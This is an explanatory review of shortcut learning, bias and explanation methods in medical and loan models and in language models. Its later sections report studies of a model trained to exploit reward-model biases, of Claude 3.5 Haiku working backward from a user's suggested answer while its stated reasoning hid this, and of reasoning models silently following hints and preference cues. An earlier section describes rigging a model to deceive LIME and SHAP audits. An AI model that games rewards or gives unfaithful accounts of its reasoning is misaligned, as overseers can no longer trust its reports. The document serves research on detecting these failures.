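All the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show that either type of explanation works better than a prediction alone. Radiologists also drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, and real heat maps are usually messier.

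### A biased model at the bedside

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to shortcuts by giving clinicians a systematically biased model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

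With an ordinary model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations, which were heat maps, did not mitigate the harm.

This is less surprising because Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician only six predictions, and a bias is a pattern across many patients. Someone auditing the model could compare hundreds of cases and look for what the errors have in common, but a clinician with a single film has to decide whether one odd-looking map means a bad model, a bad map or a sign of disease that she has overlooked.

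Even with an ordinary model, heat maps may improve people's accuracy little beyond what the model's predictions alone achieve. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. When the maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

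### Ignoring good advice

People can trust a model too little as well as too much. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: with no advice, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. Participants ignored correct advice less when they saw the annotations, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

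*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reported in October on what is evidently the same trial, now published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no advice. A reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would be right on about 88% with this advice. Reading time didn't fall significantly.

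That figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and covers only cases where the advice was correct. Because the advice was right 80% of the time, readers had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. With a worse model, or in a hospital where the model's shortcut had stopped working, over-trust could easily become the larger problem.

### Persuasive explanations

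*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) is the largest recent comparison. In the first of its two experiments, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right on ten of the 12. Some people saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

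| Help | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With each step down the table, people are more accurate when the model is right and less accurate when it is wrong. This is what one would expect if the explanations made people follow the model more without helping them to judge it. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the model is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when it is wrong. On these figures, it improves average accuracy only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. The model was right 83% of the time here, so the written explanation did improve accuracy on average.

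GPT-4V wrote its text to support whatever the model had predicted. When the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the text described the mole's irregular shape and border. This made the answer sound plausible but had no connection to how the network reached it. Results with heat maps barely differed from results with predictions alone, perhaps because most people had trouble interpreting the maps.

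In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions alone helped most and written explanations least, although the difference was not significant. Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. That may be right, since medical students relied on the model more when given the same task. But the physicians' accuracy was already so low without help that it couldn't fall much, which weakens the evidence that they resisted wrong advice.

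### Committing to an answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the model's advice straight away or only after giving their own diagnosis. The share of participants who got every case wrong that the model got wrong tended to be higher when they saw the advice first. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 percentage points higher. The team recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, though, so the recommendation is based on having fewer people repeat all of the model's errors, rather than on better overall accuracy.

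HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts. A shortcut is most likely to mislead a model on images with such features or artefacts, which is another reason for doctors to write down their own answer before seeing the model's, so that they can compare the two.

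## Finding bias in decisions about people

Besides cues that reveal how a hospital made an image, such as printed markers and scanner noise, a model can rely on facts about the person, such as race, sex or age. These facts are called *protected traits* because discrimination laws protect people from unfair treatment based on them. A shortcut is unfair treatment when it relies on a protected trait or a *proxy* for one, which is a feature correlated with the trait, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

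Using a protected trait is sometimes justified. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) points out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone might diagnose less well. But a model that relies too heavily on such averages will miss exceptions, such as men with breast cancer.

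### A loan model that never sees ethnicity

Suppose a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, using two features. *S* is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, and *N* is 1 if she lives in the north of the city. The model computes

score = −1 + 3*S* − 3*N*

and approves everyone with a score above 0. In this city, people with a steady income always repay and nobody else does, so the address is a spurious cue. The model learned it because the loan officers used to turn down people from the north.

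The city has two ethnic groups of equal size. Half of each group has a steady income, wherever they live, but 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the north.

For example, an applicant from group B who has a steady income and lives in the north scores −1, so the model refuses her. Compared with a baseline applicant who has a steady income and lives elsewhere, her address contributes −3 and her income 0. Her ethnicity also contributes 0, because it was never an input. This explanation is accurate, and an applicant from group A with the same income and address would get the same score and the same explanation.

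The error rates look very different:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 10% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 20% | 80% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 0% | 0% |

The model refuses four fifths of the creditworthy people in group B, which no explanation of a single refusal can show. But once the lender has seen the gap, explanations of individual refusals can help it find the cause. The attributions for the creditworthy people it refused all trace the refusal to the address.

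Conditional replacement, which fills in hidden features from similar cases, would give ethnicity some credit. If the lender adds ethnicity to the explanation as a feature the model doesn't use, the group B applicant's attributions relative to the average applicant are −1.05 for her address and −0.45 for her ethnicity. But this requires a record of each applicant's ethnicity, and a lender with such records can compare the error rates directly.

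It is harder to know who would have repaid, since a refused applicant never gets the chance. The lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Comparing groups' approval rates is easier, but a gap might reflect a real difference in ability to repay. Brown and colleagues compared error rates in their medical research for a similar reason. Age can affect the risk of disease, so a fair model needn't give a positive result equally often at every age.

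### Race in medical images

Medical images can contain a proxy for race that, unlike a postcode, people can't recognise. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't see in a scan. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one hospital also worked on those from other hospitals.

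The team then tried to find the cue. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the networks' AUC at about 0.95. Networks trained on images with only the finest detail still predicted race well, even when the images no longer showed recognisable anatomy.

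Heat maps didn't show how the networks predicted race. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps of randomly chosen cases and found no region that consistently explained the predictions. When the team covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Those regions may have held some of the information, but covering them could also have disturbed the network. The team also divided chest films into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and most single squares were enough for an AUC above 0.8, so the cue was present nearly everywhere and a heat map couldn't isolate it.

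The result doesn't hold equally for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, and their accuracy for race was lower at other institutions. For race, the networks seemed to rely on known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues also mention an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66.

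Hidden information can also make medicine fairer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays, offering a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Gichoya and colleagues worry less about the ability to predict race than about the risk that a diagnostic model could use race to misdiagnose Black patients, and that radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to tell. Human oversight is a weak safeguard against this, since clinicians failed to correct for a biased model even when shown its heat maps.

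### Encoding a trait and using it

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic network learns information about race without being trained to. They trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one that they trained to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the network *encodes* race, meaning that its internal values contain the information. In their preprint, they conclude that such networks are likely to use race in their decisions, but this experiment doesn't show that, because the original disease layer might give those values no weight.

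Brown and colleagues devised a *shortcut test* to tell encoding from use. The idea is to vary how much a network encodes the trait and see whether its fairness changes too. For age, the developer:

1. trains a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, and adjusts how strongly the age output influences the shared layers, so that training either strengthens the information about age or suppresses it;
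2. repeats this with 25 strengths and five random seeds, which gives 125 networks;
3. freezes each network and measures how accurately a simple model can predict age from its internal values;
4. measures how much each network's error rates vary with age;
5. computes the rank correlation between the results of steps 3 and 4.

If networks that encode more age information are also less fair, they are probably using age as a shortcut. If fairness does not vary with the amount of age information, the encoding is probably harmless and any unfairness has another cause.

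For step 4, the team fitted one curve to the share of sick patients the network flags at each age and another to the share of healthy patients it flags. The average steepness of the two curves, *s*, gives the disparity between patients Δ years apart:

disparity = e^(*s*Δ) − 1

With *s* = 0.02, performance differs by about 22% per decade of age.

In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more information about the trait were less fair.

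| Task | Trait | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, age gap widened to 11 years | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The lung fluid data also show why it isn't enough to measure how well a network encodes age. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade for networks trained on balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on the data with the widened age gap.

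For the enlarged heart, some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so using race brought no apparent benefit. The acne model missed more cases in older patients, but changing how much it encoded age didn't reliably change this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that such gaps may have other causes, such as a condition that looks different in different groups, or poorer labels for some patients. However, the acne correlation (0.18, *p* = 0.07) is nearly as large as the one they counted as a shortcut in the original lung data (0.22, *p* = 0.02), which weakens the contrast.

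The test requires knowing each patient's trait and retraining the network many times, so a hospital that bought the model can't run it. It detects whether a training method produces shortcuts but doesn't measure how much harm they do.

Later research also distinguishes between encoding a signal and using it. Achara and colleagues, who built OSCAR to test for reliance on sex by comparing heat maps, cite experiments with artificial brain scans in which networks encoded some signals without using them for the main task. Encoded bias is also difficult to remove. *ShortKit-ML*, which combines several kinds of shortcut test for medical images, cites evidence that traces of bias can remain in a network after developers try to remove the direction that represents it.

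### Explanations that a developer has rigged

The loan model's explanation correctly identified the address as the reason for its decision, but a dishonest lender could conceal such a reason. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can build a model that discriminates against real people while both methods give harmless-looking explanations of it.

The trick exploits the unnatural records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, that LIME and the common versions of SHAP create when they alter an applicant's details. A model that can recognise these records can apply an unbiased rule to them and a biased rule to real applicants. Most of the queries then test the unbiased rule, so the explanation describes that rule. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants.

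One defence is to make the queries more realistic. Saito and colleagues (2020) proposed generating LIME's altered records with a network that imitates real data, so that the model can't easily distinguish them from real records. But as with conditional replacement, the explanation may then divide the credit between ethnicity and address. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) instead look for deception by checking whether the model behaves differently on altered records than on similar real ones. Their method can then leave the suspicious records out of the explanation.

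Comparing error rates between groups is a simpler safeguard. The rigged model still discriminates against real applicants, so its decisions about them show the gap. The auditor must get those decisions from the lender's records, because the lender could supply a different model for the audit.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

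A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the contract would have cost only €10 a month and her credit score was good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her "understand and challenge the automated decision", in the words of its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the standard as concise, intelligible information about the procedures and principles behind the decision.

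The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't meet the standard anyway. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary of the case.

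The explanation "we would have approved you at a different address" might well meet this standard for the applicant from the north of the city. It would let her challenge the use of her address, but she still wouldn't learn how often the model wrongly refuses people in her group.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, so it can apply when a member of staff has the final say. It covers most of the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III, which include credit-scoring systems.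 It doesn't cover a fracture detector that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, since medical devices come under Annex I.

Most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates. A lender could therefore argue that it has no legally high-risk system to explain until then. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation. Proposed changes to the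 GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to come from factors that the lender scored, and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The commentary lets the lender pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

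These are feature attributions with two different baselines. In the loan example, both would identify the address as a factor, but they could not identify ethnicity because it was not an input to the model.

### What the law asks about the whole system

People can't use their individual right to an explanation to uncover a difference in error rates between groups, so a regulator or the lender has to look for it. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct it, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring.

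A developer looking for bias against an ethnic group usually has to know who belongs to it, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Omnibus therefore added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation they need for their work through the authority that supervises the system.

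In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Auditors of other loans often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. In the example city, an auditor who guessed ethnicity from the address alone would assign everyone in the north to group B and everyone else to group A, misclassifying 20% of each group. She would find that the model refused every creditworthy person she had assigned to group B and none she had assigned to group A, when the true rates are 80% for group B and 20% for group A.

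## Local and global explanations of language models

The loan model makes one decision about each applicant, but a language model that writes the refusal letter makes hundreds, because it produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and adds it to the text. A local explanation of a long answer therefore has to specify which of these choices it explains.

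### Attribution over words

Attribution works much the same way for text classifiers as for image classifiers, with words instead of patches. The developer can delete words and record how the score changes, as LIME does, or use gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues took the second approach with integrated gradients, which picked out the word "charles". The result is easier to read than a heat map because every highlighted item is a word.

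Generated text is harder. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and writes "No fracture is visible in the left hip." The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each token in the answer needs its own attribution. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has 200,000 contributions from prompt tokens, plus 19,900 from earlier answer tokens to later ones. Adding up each prompt token's contributions across the answer gives one number per prompt token, but that number mixes the token's effect on the diagnosis with its effect on the phrasing.

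The model's own words also affect what it writes next. Once it has written "No", the word "fracture" is easy to predict, and the attribution for "fracture" may assign most of the influence to "No". A developer who wants to explain the diagnosis can examine why the model wrote "No" rather than a word that would have started the opposite answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of comparison to study grammar. Its score is log P("are") − log P("is"), which cancels out anything that raises the probability of both verbs by the same factor.

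### Negation words and long answers

In a natural language inference test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences had used simple recipes, such as negating a sentence to contradict it. Cues left by these recipes were enough to correctly classify two thirds of the SNLI collection and more than half of MultiNLI, while guessing among the three classes would get about a third right.

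Counterexamples to the link between negation words and contradiction are scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) had a second sentence that contained a negation word and followed from the first. Standard models tended to do worst when the second sentence contained a negation word but neither followed from the first nor contradicted it.

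An attribution can't show whether a model uses this shortcut. Suppose the first sentence is "The hip is intact" and the second is "There is no break in the hip." A model with the shortcut wrongly answers "contradiction" because of "no". But a sound model also needs "no" to reach the right answer, so attributions for both models may highlight it. Deleting the word doesn't help, since the second sentence would then contradict the first. The developer has to remove the word but keep the meaning, for example by writing "The hip is unbroken." If the model now answers correctly, "no" was probably misleading it.

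*Reward models* learn from people's preferences to grade a language model's answers during training, and length is a spurious cue in their grades. Singhal and Xu (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from training with a reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that length isn't wholly irrelevant, since people often prefer detailed answers.

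*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that length bias persists even in models whose training was meant to remove it, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward. In one case, a further correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Word attributions are poorly suited to finding this cue because every word adds a little to the length. Heat maps are similarly poorly suited to finding a cue such as the sharpness of a whole film, which is spread across the image.

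### Tracing one answer through the model

Word attribution connects the prompt to the output but leaves out the steps in between. An *attribution graph* is a local explanation that is meant to show those steps for one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates internal features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

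(An internal feature is a pattern in the model's values that often represents a recognisable concept, whereas an input feature is a property of the data, such as a word.)

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build a graph:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The substitute, a *transcoder*, has millions of internal features, of which only a few are active at once.
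2. Run the prompt and record the active features.
3. Add an *error node* wherever the substitute's values differ from the original's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
4. Freeze the *attention patterns*, which control how the model moves information between words.
5. Multiply each feature's activation by the weight of its connection to each later feature, which gives its contribution.
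6. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and connects to the "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. This calculation is again gradient times input. The contributions add up exactly because the developer has frozen or replaced the parts of the model that would make the slopes change.

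The graph needs error nodes to represent the original model accurately. Without them, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Nobody can interpret an error node, so researchers report how much of the graph depends on them. *Completeness* measures the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words. The *replacement score* measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

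Suppose the output and two features leading to it form a chain, and each gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for the test model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) raised completeness on another model from 0.89 to 0.90 and the replacement score from 0.58 to 0.62, which still left more than a third of the influence without a complete path.

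A graph can have small errors and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that a change to the substitute model should have the same effect as a change to the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested their graph on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs leave a large part of the model's computation unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

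### A catalogue of internal features

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a language model's values as a mix of a few dictionary entries, as it does for an image model. People name each entry, or feature, by reading the passages that activate it most. This comes closer to a global explanation because the same dictionary applies to every prompt, even though the activations change with the text.

A catalogue of features doesn't show how the model uses them. Ameisen and colleagues could read some of the permanent connections between their transcoder's features. For instance, "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features feed into a feature for "say a number ending in 5". Most connections were harder to read because of interference between unrelated features. The features in a catalogue can also be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", and no single feature was active on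 all twelve.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets both kinds of explanation from one linear model, fitted across a whole dataset to predict the answer from the features. The size of a feature's coefficient is its global importance, and that size multiplied by the feature's activation on a prompt is its importance for that prompt. A feature with a coefficient of 3 therefore has no importance for a text where it is inactive, just as the marker has none for patient A's film.

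A catalogue can also reveal a habit that no single answer would. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. One feature, which responded to descriptions of those biases in ordinary text, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start an unwanted extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

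### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to remove a spurious cue from a classifier, in a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on the internal values of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

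The team used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal feature affected the classifier, and found 67 that mattered. They read passages that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. Many of these 55 promoted words associated with women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same imbalanced set of biographies.

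| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the middle column, "professor" counts as a match for a man and "nurse" for a woman, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The original classifier's figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but 25% for female professors and male nurses.

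SHIFT brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data without using any examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues say that the person who judges the features needn't know the cue beforehand. This experiment doesn't test that, because they planted the cue themselves. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of passages, and a subtler cue might look like legitimate evidence.

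### Larger models and simpler rivals

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, which has about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, removing the features raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 77.1%. After the removal, predictions matched gender 52.8% of the time, so the cue was almost gone. But the classifier presumably hadn't learned to give enough weight to the remaining evidence. Retraining raised its accuracy to 96.0%.

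*SAEBench* (2025), which turns SHIFT into an automated test of sparse autoencoders, divides the improvement by the largest improvement one could expect:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

Without retraining, the Pythia experiment scores 0.86 by this formula and the Gemma one 0.25.

A simpler method nearly matched SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B, reaching 94.7% without a sparse autoencoder. It compares each biography with a list of named concepts and classifies it from the similarities. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report the same pattern more widely. Simple baselines identified spurious correlations about as well as sparse autoencoders, which had at first seemed promising for this task. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were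 worse than *linear probes* (linear classifiers trained directly on the model's internal values) at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so a catalogue should be better at finding cues that nobody suspects. Kantamneni and colleagues' result weakens that argument, though better catalogues might still have this advantage.

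Removing a feature can also remove useful information. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features for formatting, such as bold text, to stop reward models from favouring answers that merely look tidy. Suppressing features found in one reward model made other reward models more accurate on hard comparisons but less accurate on easy ones, possibly because formatting can also indicate clear structure.

### The model's own account of its reasoning

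Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning token by token, like any other text. It may leave out the cue that decided the answer, even though it reads like a local explanation in plain words.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find an example of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward from a suggested answer. They gave the model a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't readily calculate, and then multiplying by 5 to get the final answer. They also told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the team suggested other answers, Claude's written reasoning consistently arrived at those instead.

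To measure such omissions on a larger scale, researchers ask a question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer to C, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it:

disclosure rate = hint-changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all hint-changed answers

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a disclosure rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and reported rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 percentage points, so a disclosure rate is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

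In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will miss most of them. The measured rates also depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

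The newest measurements use conditions similar to those of AI agents, which read emails and files as well as the user's request. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cue was a person's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. It appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails and notes.

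The scoring was stricter than in the hint tests. The reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer, since it can mention a preference without stating that the model will act on it. For all 15 models, the reasoning stated this intention less often when the cue came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the cue. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

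A low rate matters only if the model often follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculate

silent use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

Silent use is the share of all answers that follow a cue without the reasoning disclosing it. If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning discloses it in 60% of those, silent use is 20%. Silent use was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, depending on the model. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent use of cues in the user's message increased.

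The team also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had followed a preference. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read the reasoning. For cues in the user's message, this was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than when it could read only the conversation and the answer. For cues from tools, the reasoning had no detectable benefit.

### What carries over from images

Local explanations of text classifiers can also miss a spurious cue that is absent from the input being explained. The attribution for a biography without pronouns or other signs of gender may look reasonable even if the classifier uses gender whenever it can. Matched test sets also work for text, and developers can sometimes build them by rewriting existing examples. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a biography is far easier than making the noise in an X-ray match that of another scanner.

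Internal features can also separate properties that share the same pixels or the same word, which a heat map can't. In a biography, the word "she" might activate one feature for women and another for the subject of a sentence. A developer can then remove the first feature and keep the second.

A language model's stated reasoning has no close equivalent in an ordinary image classifier, and the usual checks on heat maps don't apply to it. For example, a paragraph of reasoning has no total to compare with the model's score, as the values from integrated gradients do. It can also be fluent and look complete while leaving out a hint that influenced the answer.
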